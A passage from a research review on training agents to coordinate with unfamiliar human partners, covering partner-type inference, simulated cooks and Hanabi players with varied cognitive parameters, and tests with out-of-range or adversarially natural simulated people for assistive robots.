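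According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), an agent trained as a single best response to a whole population tends to become a static generalist that plays the same way with every partner. Other methods therefore have the agent explicitly infer what kind of partner it has. One estimates the partner's skill level from earlier episodes and gives the estimate to the policy. Others keep a library of strategies and check, within an episode, how well each explains the partner's recent actions.

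The agent may also need to find out what its partner could do differently. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that an agent trained only with partners who never change learns to follow its partner, even one that could have switched to something better. A new cook who adopts the kitchen's routine will never learn that the others would have been happy to swap jobs. Their method adds training partners that can each adapt to some conventions but not others, so the agent has to try out a better convention and give it up if the partner doesn't follow. When paired with artificial partners that knew several conventions, agents trained this way outperformed those trained with earlier methods. People might find such probing annoying, and training would take account of that only if the reward included a penalty for it.

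### Inferring a bias in order to give advice

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) uses explicit inference about a cognitive model. Its assistant suggests actions to a simulated person, who stays in control. The assistant doesn't know what the person values (parameters ω) or how the person's thinking is biased (parameters θ). This problem is harder than the one in a cooking game, where everyone's goal is known.

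The simulated person responds to advice in two stages. The person first picks an action a by a version of the Boltzmann rule, using values Q̂ from their own, possibly mistaken, view of the problem. Then they compare it with the suggestion a′ and switch with probability

$$P(a\to a')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_2(\hat Q(a')-\hat Q(a))}}$$

Comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them, so β₂ is higher than the first-stage β. In one experiment, it is ten times higher. At β₂ = 20, a person accepts a suggestion they consider better by 0.1 88% of the time. They may still reject a suggestion that is really better if their bias makes them undervalue it.

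The assistant starts with a prior distribution over both sets of parameters, represented by a thousand or more imagined people. After each response from the person it is advising, it gives more weight to the imagined people who would probably have responded that way. To choose its next suggestion, it runs several hundred thousand short simulations, each time drawing one imagined person according to the current weights and playing out a possible exchange with them. It then gives the suggestion with the best estimated long-run result. The simulations include later responses, so a suggestion can score well because it would reveal what kind of person the assistant is advising.

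In one experiment, simulated people plan a day trip from 100 sights. About half of the people have an anchoring bias and refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant identified the bias parameters with 95% accuracy after two interactions. From the twelfth interaction on, it did significantly better than versions that assumed nobody or everybody had the bias. Before that, the bias made little difference because the best suggestions were nearby.

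In the other experiment, the person manages stock for three products over 50 steps and systematically over- or underestimates demand. The table gives the average total reward over 20 runs:

| Assistance | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Advice, assuming the person underestimates demand | 173.3 |
| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice, assuming the person overestimates demand | 179.9 |
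| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 |
| Full automation with the person's true goals known | 187.6 |

Inferring the bias gave a statistically significant gain of 6 to 12 points over the fixed assumptions. But even the worst fixed assumption provided about 80% of the total benefit of advice. One likely reason is that the person can reject a bad suggestion, which limits the harm from a wrong assumption. A robot that acts directly on a wrong assumption lacks this protection.

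The simulated people in these experiments all followed the same cognitive model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a human. The results therefore show how much inference helps when the cognitive model is correct.

### Tracking a partner who changes

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real people. Its method, TALENTS, uses a generative model to learn styles of play, as GAMMA does. It learns them from recordings of artificial agents and has no parameters for rationality or planning depth. It then sorts the styles into clusters and treats each cluster as a type of partner. During training, the agent plays with partners generated from one cluster at a time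 and receives the cluster's label, so it learns a different response to each type.

With a new partner there is no label, so the agent keeps a weight w for each of the K types. After each action b by the partner, it updates them with a rule called fixed share:

$$w_c\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w_c\,p_c(b)^{\eta}}{\sum_k w_k\,p_k(b)^{\eta}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here p_c(b) is the probability that type c would have taken that action, and η sets the speed of learning. If η = 1 and α = 0, the update is Bayes' rule. A positive α returns a little weight to every type, which is the correct update if the partner switches to a random type with probability α at each step. The agent then plays its response to the type with the highest weight.

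The difference is large when people change. Suppose a partner of the β = 3 type makes 50 correct choices, then gets tired and starts to behave like the β = 0.5 type. Under Bayes' rule, the odds for β = 3 have by then reached 1.7 billion to 1, and it takes about 43 further choices on average to bring them back to even. With α = 0.05, the weight on β = 0.5 never falls below about 7%, and two errors in a row raise it to 81%. The drawback is that the agent can never be more than about 93% sure that a steady partner has β = 3, and one error raises the weight on β = 0.5 to 38%.

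Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the artificial partner with a different one halfway through the game. A version without the α term kept responding to the old partner and scored lower in the second half. Across four kitchens with unfamiliar artificial partners, TALENTS averaged 431 points, GAMMA 323 and an ordinary best response to the population 195. But in the divided kitchen, TALENTS scored 28 and the ordinary best response 70. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a longer paper on the same method, attributes this to weak partners. Neither cook can serve a soup alone in that kitchen, so a weak partner leaves the agent almost no reward to learn from, and the training procedure then chose such partners more often.

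The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute rounds in one of three kitchens, with TALENTS, GAMMA and the ordinary best response as partners. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also rated TALENTS as a more fluent and more trustworthy partner than the ordinary best response. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks, and the reported statistics suggest that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores and 64 in the analysis of ratings.

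This is good evidence that an agent built to infer types can work better with people on average, but weaker evidence that the inference was the reason. TALENTS also differed from GAMMA in how it grouped and selected its training partners, and the researchers tested the version without the α term only with artificial partners. A study in which people worked with the same agent with its inference switched off would separate the two explanations.

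TALENTS also never learns to test its partner. It always receives the correct label in training, so it has no reason to act to find out the partner's type. With people, it can only watch what they happen to do, and an agent that begins with a cautious policy like B may wait a long time before it sees behavior that helps identify the type.

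## What have experiments with randomized cognitive partners found?

The results of TALENTS with people are only indirect evidence for partners built from a cognitive model. Four other studies trained agents with partners that had human limits or biases, and varied those traits across partners. The two oldest, from 2021 and 2022, predate most current methods. But one is the only large side-by-side test of varied and unvaried populations, and the other has the most evidence from people.

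### A simulated cook with ten parameters

In 2021, Knott and colleagues tested the proposal by Carroll and colleagues to train an agent with many human models at once. Some of the models were behaviour clones, each trained on about 15 recorded games per kitchen. The others were versions of the planning cook described earlier. Knott and colleagues call it a Theory of Mind agent, because it can take account of what its partner seems to be doing. It has ten parameters:

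| Parameter | What it controls | Hand-picked values |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | How many jobs on the list the cook plans together | 1 to 4 |
| Greediness | Chance of taking the most urgent job without planning for the team | 0 to 1 |
| Attention to the partner | Chance of leaving out a job that the partner already seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Persistence | Chance of keeping the current goal at each time step | 0 to 1 |
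| Pausing | Chance of standing still at each time step | Within 0.2 of the fitted value |
| Thinking | Chance of waiting after finishing a small task | 0 to 0.4 |
| Compliance | Chance of stepping aside after bumping into the partner | 0 to 1 |
| Path teamwork | Chance of allowing for the partner when choosing a path | 0 to 1 |
| Rationality coefficient | How reliably the cook follows the shortest path | 1 to 20 |
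| Random action | Chance of a completely random action | 0 |

Varying the pausing parameter alone produces very different cooks. Its fitted value averaged 0.6, because people can't think and press keys as fast as the game runs. A cook at 0.4 acts in 60% of time steps, three times as often as one at 0.8.

The team first tried to generate varied cooks by fitting the model to recorded play. Their algorithm draws parameter sets more often the better they fit the recordings, and it produced cooks that were nearly all alike. This is expected if the fit pools everyone's games, because the draws then reflect only uncertainty about one typical player. The team therefore kept the best-fitting cook as a single partner and chose the parameters for larger populations by hand, playing against the cooks to check that they still seemed human. For comparison, they also drew parameters at random from all the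 values the program accepts.

### Unit tests for cooperation

Knott and colleagues measured each agent's average reward with 20 partners it had not trained with, ten clones and ten planning cooks. But unusual situations rarely come up in a sample of games, so an agent that fails badly in some of them can still have a high average. Trial games with real people were no better a test, because people varied so much that a clear result would have needed a huge sample.

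The team's solution was the unit test, which programmers use to check that software gives the right result in one specific case. Each test puts the agent in a chosen position with a particular partner and checks whether it does the obviously right thing within a time limit. The suite had ten kinds of test:

- Five concern the state of the kitchen. For instance, if a finished soup is sitting on a counter, the agent should pick it up and deliver it.
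- Three concern the partner's behaviour. If the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, the agent should move.
- Two also require memory. The partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this and take over its jobs.

Every test had several starting positions, and the team ran it 50 times. They left out situations where the right action depends on the partner's preferences, such as whether to fetch an onion or a dish when the partner is empty-handed. The tests therefore omit many of the cases where knowing the individual would help most.

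The team also put the simulated partners themselves through the tests:

| Partner | Kitchen tests | Partner tests | Partner tests with memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best behaviour clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planning cook, fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Planning cook, set to be as capable as possible | 86% | 95% | 75% | not reported |

The most capable planning cook passed more tests than any agent trained by trial and error, none of which scored above 65%. It also passed more of the memory tests, although it stores no information about its partner. A high score on the memory tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent has inferred what kind of partner it has, because an agent can pass many of them by doing whatever job is left undone, without inferring why its partner stopped.

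### Populations helped with clones but not with planning cooks

Each training method was run five times in each of four new kitchens, and the main results are averages over those kitchens. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved the average reward and the scores on every category of test. Training with 20 planning cooks instead of one usually made no difference or made the agent worse.

Cooks with random parameters were better training partners than cooks chosen by hand to be as different as possible, except in two clear cases in a kitchen with a narrow corridor. Agents trained only with planning cooks did worse than agents trained with clones or with a mix of ten planning cooks and ten clones. Agents trained with the mix earned more reward than those trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the tests. The whole gain came from the kitchen with the corridor, and the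 mixed group had an advantage in reward because half of the test partners were planning cooks.

The team also raised scores on most of the tests by starting practice games from positions taken from recordings of people, a change that had nothing to do with partners. Average reward stayed the same with clones and fell with planning cooks, so a designer looking only at reward would have rejected the change. The change also removed the one advantage of training with a single planning cook, better performance in unfamiliar kitchen states.

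Knott and colleagues were surprised that populations of clones and populations of planning cooks had opposite effects. They tentatively suggest that the planning cooks differed too much for the agent to learn to work with all of them. The clones were more alike, since they had learned from the same games and differed only in their random starting points.

To explore this, the team trained a separate agent with each of the 20 hand-picked cooks in one of the original kitchens. The agents' scores varied widely, which Knott and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But the variation shows only that some cooks are much worse to learn from than others, and those cooks could lower the results for the whole population even if the agent had no difficulty with variety. A more direct check would pair the population-trained agent with each cook and compare its score with that of the agent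 trained only with that cook. Much lower scores with most cooks would mean that the population-trained agent had either failed to learn or had to compromise between cooks who needed different responses.

The comparison between one planning cook and 20 also changed both the number of cooks and how closely they matched human play. The single cook was the best match, and the team had made the others different by moving them away from that match. The larger population may have done worse because its members were less realistic.

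Performance improved slowly as the population grew, up to the largest size tested, 500 cooks, so the number of partners was not the obstacle. This improvement is consistent with the range being too wide, because extra cooks can fill the gaps between existing ones and make the range easier to learn. The success of random parameters also fits this explanation if the random cooks behaved more alike than the hand-picked ones. They may well have, since drawing the rationality coefficient uniformly between 1 and 20 produces mostly cooks who rarely make mistakes.

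The training may also have been too limited. The agent's network was small, and training stopped once the reward had not improved for 5 million steps, which could happen early with a difficult population. Knott and colleagues think a larger network and longer training might solve the problem. The success of fictitious co-play, whose 96 partners differed greatly in skill, gives this view some support.

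### Partners of graded skill in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. Two players try to build five coloured piles, each running from 1 to 5, and use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about their cards. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three wrong plays scores 0. Players rely heavily on conventions about what a hint means, so playing well with a stranger is hard.

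In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) built Hanabi partners of different skill with the λ rule, which improves on a clone of human play by an adjustable amount. They trained the clone on 235,000 games from an online platform, then generated 250,000 new games in which both players searched for better moves than the clone's. They drew each player's λ from one of four bell curves, centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10, and kept it fixed for the whole game. Generating the games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. They then trained a single network to imitate all these games, with the centre of the bell curve as an extra input, so that changing this input changes the partner's skill without another search.

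The resulting partners varied little in skill. Pairs at λ = 10, the weakest setting, averaged 21.8 points, and pairs at λ = 1 averaged 22.7. The people in the recorded games averaged 15.9. The partners outscored them partly because the clone always plays its most likely move instead of choosing each move as often as people do, which raises its own average to 19.7. The method only adds skill to the clone, so the population has strong and very strong players but no beginners.

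The agent learned a best response to these partners, whose skill setting changed with each game. A penalty for departing from human-like moves kept it from exploiting quirks of the simulated partners that people wouldn't share. In games with people, it also searched for better moves at each turn. The search assumed a partner of unspecified skill, so the agent didn't explicitly estimate how good its partner was.

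The team compared this agent with an ordinary best response to the clone in two trials. In the first, 56 people recruited from gaming forums and social media played anonymously with each of the two agents and with a human expert. The experts had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The table shows the average scores, with standard errors:

| Participants' own rating | Number | With a human expert | With the best response to the clone | With the agent trained on graded partners |
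|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 ± 7.1 |
| Beginner | 17 | 9.1 ± 2.7 | 14.8 ± 2.4 | 14.5 ± 2.6 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 19.5 ± 1.6 | 18.5 ± 1.8 |
| Expert | 14 | 23.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 ± 2.4 | 19.3 ± 2.1 |
| Everyone | 56 | 14.5 ± 1.5 | 16.7 ± 1.3 | 17.2 ± 1.3 |

The two agents did about equally well overall. Apart from the two newcomers, the new agent's largest advantage was with experts, as one would expect from a population of strong players, but the groups are too small to establish this. Both agents scored higher on average than the human experts, though the new agent's lead of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 standard errors if the games are treated as independent. Experts still did best with other experts, who tend to know the same published conventions.

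In the second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. The new agent averaged 22.2 points over 113 games, and the clone's best response averaged 21.2 over 111. The new agent also had a higher share of perfect games, 32% against 23%. Hu and colleagues report p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. These values match the published standard errors only under a one-sided test that treats each game as independent. A two-sided test would give about 0.19 and 0.12, so chance could easily explain both differences.

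Scores varied by about 6 points from game to game in this trial. With that much variation, a study would need about 540 games with each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point. The team lacked the resources to run that many games, or enough to test the parts of its method separately. Even if the advantage is real, it could come from the graded partners, the penalty or the search during play.

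*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a cheaper way to test Hanabi agents. Researchers can test their agents with simulated human players, which the organizers run so that nobody can train against them directly. The organizers released only 3,079 recorded games, just over 1% of the number Hu and colleagues used. The small dataset makes the benchmark more relevant to cognitive models, which are most useful when recordings are scarce.

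### Partners with psychological biases

In *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an Overcooked agent as a best response to a pool of partners with known human biases, using no recordings of human play. According to the project page *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the biases they explored include confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits one's existing beliefs), anchoring (staying too close to a first guess) and loss aversion (weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain).

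Like the false beliefs described earlier, these biases produce consistent mistakes. A cook who believes the partner always fetches dishes, and ignores evidence to the contrary, will leave the dishes to a partner who isn't fetching them.

Bansal and colleagues report that including the biases improved performance compared with methods whose partner populations lacked them. The workshop paper's abstract doesn't state the size of the improvement or which partners the evaluation used, so it doesn't show how much the biases would help agents work with people.

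### Slow reactions and limited eyesight

In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues randomly drew perceptual and motor limits for 45 simulated partners in the spacecraft-landing game, where the trained agent controls the main engine and the partner controls the side thrusters. Each partner has an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds for processing what it sees, 60 to 80 for pressing a key, and 120 to 150 for recovering before it can act again. The program draws these averages independently, but it uses a single number to set how well the partner sees both speed and tilt, so a partner that notices one well also notices the other well.

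Before testing the trained agent, the researchers checked whether the constrained partners played like people. Twenty people from the researchers' department and their colleagues, all new to the game, each played ten games, controlling the whole craft alone. The 45 constrained partners and 45 unconstrained agents played from the same ten starting positions. The researchers described each player by 22 averages, including how long they held each key, how often they changed direction and how fast they descended.

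They then measured how far apart the groups were with energy distance:

$$\mathcal E(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb E|X-Y|-\mathbb E|X-X'|-\mathbb E|Y-Y'|$$

X and X′ are two players picked at random from one group, and Y and Y′ are two from the other. The first term depends on how much players in one group differ from players in the other, and the other two terms subtract the variation within each group. The result is 0 only if the two groups have the same distribution.

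Suppose the only feature measured is how long a key is held, and half of all people hold it for 300 milliseconds and half for 500, while every simulated partner holds it for 400. A person and a partner always differ by 100 milliseconds. Two people picked at random differ by 0 or 200, which averages 100, and two partners never differ. The energy distance is therefore 2 × 100 − 100 − 0 = 100, even though both groups average 400. If the partners were split between 300 and 500 in the same way as people, the distance would be 2 × 100 − 100 − 100 = 0. The measure therefore detects simulated partners that match people on average but don't vary as people do.

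The researchers rescaled the 22 features to make them comparable and calculated a single distance across all of them. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people, and the unconstrained agents were 7.41 from them. For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the 20 people into two random groups of ten, which were 1.19 apart on average and between 0.57 and 3.03 apart in 95% of the splits. The constrained partners were therefore still clearly distinguishable from people. The ordering is more reliable than the distances. The constrained partners were closer to the people than the unconstrained agents were in 99.9% of the resamples, but 1.19 is an imprecise standard because small groups differ a good deal by chance.

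Some individual features show where the match was good and where it failed. The table gives the average for each group, with the standard deviation between players in brackets:

| Feature | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press (ms) | 299 (80) | 280 (98) | 47 (9) |
| Length of a main-engine press (ms) | 562 (171) | 353 (49) | 98 (42) |
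| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 (0.25) | 1.62 (0.42) | 6.12 (2.97) |
| Time to correct a tilt (ms) | 286 (132) | 131 (47) | 146 (77) |
| Share of time with neither control in use | 0.45 (0.08) | 0.31 (0.13) | 0.45 (0.06) |
| Preference for one side | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.17 (0.08) |
| Score | 77 (211) | 109 (50) | 286 (8) |

The limits made the partners' key presses much more like people's, especially for the side thrusters, which the partner controls in the team game. But the constrained partners corrected tilts in less than half the time people took. Their average of 131 milliseconds is shorter than their combined delay for seeing and acting, which averages at least 140 milliseconds, so they must often have started correcting before the craft reached the angle at which the measurement begins. One likely reason is that the researchers limited how well the partners could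 see the craft's angle but not how fast it was rotating, which a partner can use to anticipate the angle.

The partners also lacked much of the variation between people. The standard deviation of the scores was 211 for people and 50 for the partners. Averaging over 30 games for each partner and only ten for each person explains some of this gap, but probably not most. People tended either to land consistently or to fail nearly every time. Each partner had trained until it played about as well as its limits allowed, so some partners were slow but none had yet to learn to fly. Most partners also lacked the lasting preference for one side that many people showed. On half of the 22 features, however, the partners varied more than people did. These were mostly features such as how often they pressed a key and how long they waited, while people varied more in how the landing turned out.

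### Cross-play with four kinds of partner

Simmons and colleagues compared their agent with three others. The first trained with a population of 45 fully trained agents. The second used fictitious co-play with 45 partners, saved at three stages of training. The researchers left out the untrained stage because a partner that can't steer crashes the craft whatever the agent does. The third learned together with a single partner, the two taking turns to improve. The team trained each type of agent ten times and tested it in cross-play, with artificial partners it had not trained with. The tests used 15 partners of each of the four kinds and totaled 96,000 games.

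| How the agent trained | New partners of the kind it trained with | Partners of the other three kinds | Other kinds, leaving out constrained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 267 | 267 |
| Population of trained agents | 278 | 243 | 268 |
| Fictitious co-play | 280 | 233 | 258 |
| Together with one partner | 243 | 223 | 247 |

In the first two columns of scores, the agent trained with constrained partners is the only one that does better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with its own. Simmons and colleagues present this as evidence that its performance doesn't depend on how its training partners were made. But they acknowledge that constrained partners are the hardest for every agent. Their agent's test with unfamiliar partners therefore leaves out the hardest kind, while the other three agents' tests include it.

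The last column, calculated from the published averages, removes this effect. The drop shrinks from 35 points to 10 for the population-trained agent and from 48 to 23 for fictitious co-play. The agent that trained with one partner gains 5 points instead of losing 20. Most of the other methods' apparent fragility therefore came from the difficulty of the constrained partners.

A fairer comparison pairs the agents with the same partners, of kinds that neither agent trained with. Here, the agent trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points below the population-trained agent and 4.0 points above the fictitious co-play agent, but neither difference was statistically significant. It scored significantly higher than the agent trained with one partner, by 27.5 points. Practice with slow and inconsistent partners did not make the agent noticeably worse with fast, precise ones, so this experiment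 shows no sign of the drop in performance that randomizing over a wide range can cause in robotics.

The benefit was also small with constrained partners that were new to all the agents, where it should have been largest. The agent trained for such partners beat fictitious co-play by 21 points (95% interval 0.1 to 44), and its 10.5-point lead over the population-trained agent was not significant. An agent that had never trained with partners with human limits therefore did almost as well with them as one that had trained only with such partners. The advantage with people could be just as small if they resemble the constrained partners, or it could be larger, since people differ in ways that neither population covered.

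The team plans to test this with 100 participants, recruited through the university. Each will play 20 games alone, 20 with each of the four types of agent and another 20 alone. Participants will meet different copies of each agent, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. The researchers will count their hypothesis as supported only if the new agent scores significantly higher than each of the other three. The trial will also show whether cross-play ranks agents in the same order as people do. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

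### The missing comparisons

The four studies show that an agent can learn to cooperate with partners whose cognitive parameters vary, but not yet that it serves people better as a result. To isolate the effect of randomization, researchers would have to train two agents with the same cognitive model, one with varied parameters and one with typical values, and test both with people. Knott and colleagues came closest, but their varied cooks also matched people less well, and all of their test partners were artificial. Hu and colleagues could have added an agent trained at a single λ, and Simmons and colleagues could have trained one with 45 partners that all had the same average delays.

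It is also unclear whether simulated partners need to make humanlike mistakes. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* trained agents with varied, deliberately imperfect partners without using a cognitive model. In its trial with 40 people, these agents earned more reward and collided with their partners less often than the alternatives. A trial comparing agents trained with each kind of partner could show whether realistic mistakes are worth the extra work of modelling them.

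Knott and colleagues varied nine parameters at once by hand, and Simmons and colleagues varied four, so neither study shows which ones mattered. Fixing one parameter at a time while varying the rest would show this, but it requires a new agent for each parameter.

There is little evidence about which people benefit most. Hu and colleagues split their results by skill but had only two newcomers and 17 beginners. Simmons and colleagues plan to compare participants by age and gaming experience, to see whether their agent helps everyone or mainly those who struggle on their own.

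## What happens when a person lies outside the sampled range?

People differ in more ways than any simulator varies, so an agent will eventually work with someone whose behaviour no parameter setting in the sampled range reproduces. How much this matters depends on what the simulation left out and on whether the person needs the agent to act differently.

### Three ways to be outside

In the simplest case, a person's value for one parameter lies beyond the end of the sampled range. Simmons and colleagues gave their simulated partners average visual delays of 80 to 110 milliseconds, so a person who averages 200 milliseconds falls outside the range. A designer can include this person by widening it.

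A person can also fall outside the sampled range by combining ordinary values in a way that never occurred in training. Suppose the program samples planning depth and motor skill as correlated traits and never produces a far-sighted planner with clumsy hands. A chess player with a tremor is then outside the range, even though the agent has trained with far-sighted partners and with clumsy ones. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same case for friction and gravity. It warns that a policy can't learn that two factors vary independently if they never do so in training, which makes every kind of generalization harder. Sampling the traits independently would cover the chess player.

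Widening the sampled range doesn't help with a trait that the model leaves out. For example, a cook might always use the left-hand pot in a kitchen where the left pot is better half the time and the right pot is better by the same amount the other half. This cook picks the better pot 50% of the time, so the best-fitting rationality parameter is β = 0, which describes someone who chooses at random, even though the cook is perfectly predictable. A random cook would use the left pot 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, and every other value of β makes such a run even less likely. Laidlaw and Dragan criticize the Boltzmann rule for failing to capture this kind of consistent error, which the designer can cover only by adding the habit to the model.

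Some evidence suggests that better sampling helps when the model contains the trait. In one test from *Assistax* (2025), a set of tests for assistive robots, a robot trains with 5 simulated people and is then tested with 625 others, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the first five. The robot's score dropped with the new people, but the drop was considerably smaller when training included more people or when both groups were drawn evenly from the whole population.

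An agent can sometimes work nearly as well with a person unlike its simulated partners. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) trained an agent that moves around, handles objects and can ask its user which object is meant. In training, a language model played the user and its replies averaged 30 words, while a real user's averaged four. The agent still succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with the real user, compared with 29 with the simulated one. The extra failures came mainly when a short reply didn't distinguish the right object from similar ones nearby.

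### Leaving out a quarter of the simulated people

*Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much worse a robot does with an out-of-range partner by excluding a quarter of the possible people from training. In the paper's reaching task, the simulated person is a point on a flat surface, and a robot arm has to push this person to a target that only the person knows. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to the direction of the target, which lets the robot work out where to go. The 36 training partners had targets in three quarters of a circle, and the 12 test partners had theirs in the remaining quarter.

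In the other main task, a robot arm mounted on a wheelchair scratches an itch whose position it can't see. The team created the simulated people by training a person and a robot together to relieve the itch, then reserved the itches in one quarter of the person's arm for testing. In the simplest version, the itches lie along a line. In a harder version, they can be anywhere on the surface of the person's arm, and the hardest version also varies how willing the person is to move.

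Their method, PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), never receives the simulator's parameters. A recurrent network compresses the last few steps of the interaction into four numbers, z, which serve as a description of the partner. The robot's policy uses z to choose its actions, and another network uses it to predict the person's next movement, b. Training reduces the error of that prediction plus a penalty:

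$$\lVert \hat b(z)-b\rVert^2+c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid \text{history})\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)$$

The penalty keeps the descriptions close to a standard bell curve, which makes the network more likely to give similar people similar descriptions. Since the prediction error doesn't depend on reward, the robot can keep reducing it after training. The robot records 25 episodes with a new person, about two and a half minutes of interaction, and makes up to five small corrections to the network.

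The table gives each score as a fraction of the reward earned by an oracle, a reference robot that has information the trained robot lacks. The plain recurrent network has memory but no separate description of the partner.

| Task | PALM, people inside the range | PALM, people outside | PALM, outside, after adjustment | Plain recurrent network, inside | Plain recurrent network, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
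| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Itch anywhere, varied movement | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

PALM lost about half of its score outside the sampled range in the reaching task and about a third in the simplest itch task. In that itch task, the plain network did slightly better than PALM with people inside the range but only half as well with people outside it, so a designer who tested both robots only inside the range would have chosen the one that did worse outside it.

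The prediction explains only part of PALM's advantage. Removing only the prediction lowered the score with unfamiliar people from 0.38 to 0.30 in the reaching task, but raised it from 0.48 to 0.50 in the simplest itch task. Most of the lead over the plain network in that task must therefore come from other differences, such as giving the policy the current observation separately from the summary of the past. Adjusting to the new person added 0.01 to 0.05 to the score, which in three of the four tasks was less than the variation between training runs.

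The reaching test was also easier than it sounds. Directions wrap around, so the quarter left out of training had training directions on both sides, and no test target was much more than 45 degrees from the nearest one. A person with an extreme value of β or reaction time, however, has training partners on only one side. Every test partner differed from the training partners in a trait that the simulator varied, so the experiment provides no evidence about traits the simulator lacked.

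### Why the simulator's own parameters generalized worse

Another approach is to give the robot the simulator's parameters in training and teach it to estimate them. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a method for walking robots, does this with friction and payload. It first trains a policy that receives the true values in compressed form, then trains a second network to recover the compressed values from recent experience. He and colleagues applied RMA to their simulated people, using either the coordinates of the itch or an arbitrary identity number for each person. These versions coped with the training partners in the reaching task but did worse than PALM with unfamiliar ones.

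The team's explanation is that identity numbers make every person equally different from every other and carry no information about behaviour, so the network can arrange people in ways that make no sense for anyone new. In the reaching task, the natural arrangement is a ring, with people whose targets lie in neighbouring directions next to each other. RMA did not learn a ring. PALM learned one with a gap, and its descriptions of the unfamiliar people fell partly into that gap.

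Cognitive parameters could cause similar trouble. All high values of β produce nearly the same behaviour, so if a network were trained to recover β, much of its training would go toward distinguishing values that hardly differ in effect. He and colleagues tested only physical traits, so this remains a conjecture.

Researchers still use prediction to learn about partners. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained partly on prediction anticipated the movements of human strangers better than chance, and its estimates of their skill correlated loosely with the Overcooked experience they reported. But its predictions were less accurate for people who scored lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled people may move more predictably. Another possible explanation is that unskilled people resemble the training partners less.

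### Natural movements that make a robot fail

PALM's designers chose in advance how the test partners would be unusual. In 2023, four of the five researchers published a method that searches for unusual partners who cause failures. He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, call it RIGID. It trains a simulated person to lower the robot's score, with a penalty that discourages unnatural movement:

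$$\max_{\pi'}\ \big[-J(\pi,\pi')-\lambda\,D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]$$

Here π is the robot's fixed policy, π₀ is the simulated person it trained with, and π′ is the new person. D measures how far the new person's movements are from the original's. The new person is purely hostile when λ = 0 and copies the original when λ is very large.

1. Record 40 episodes, about ten minutes in all, of the original simulated person with the robot.
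2. Choose a value of λ and train a new person by reinforcement learning. At the same time, train a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the new movements from the recorded ones.
3. Plot the new person as a point. One axis is naturalness, the share of movements that the discriminator mistakes for the original's, and the other is how badly the robot scores.
4. Repeat with other values of λ, adding more of them where naturalness changes most, and connect the outermost points.

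The resulting line is the natural-adversarial frontier. For any person on it, the search found nobody who was both more natural and more damaging. A smaller area under the line means a more robust robot. Computing each frontier took 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor-core time.

The team tested this on itch-scratching robots that succeeded nearly every time with the person they had trained with. The search found many people who behaved moderately naturally and still made the robots fail. To check whether the search had missed anything worse, eight novices used two of the robots in virtual reality, and one author, acting as an expert, tried to make the robots collide with the user. Everything these nine people did fell below the frontier. The expert also found the robot with the larger area easier to break, simply by extending an arm.

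A test with eight novices can't establish that the frontier covers ordinary users. If 31% of users moved in ways that put them above the frontier, a sample of eight would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. In a separate check, 15 people compared movements from the search with those of the earlier participants and saw little difference when the discriminator had rated the two as equally natural.

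The researchers then compared four ways of training a robot:

| Training | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with one simulated person | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Ordinary, then practice with failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

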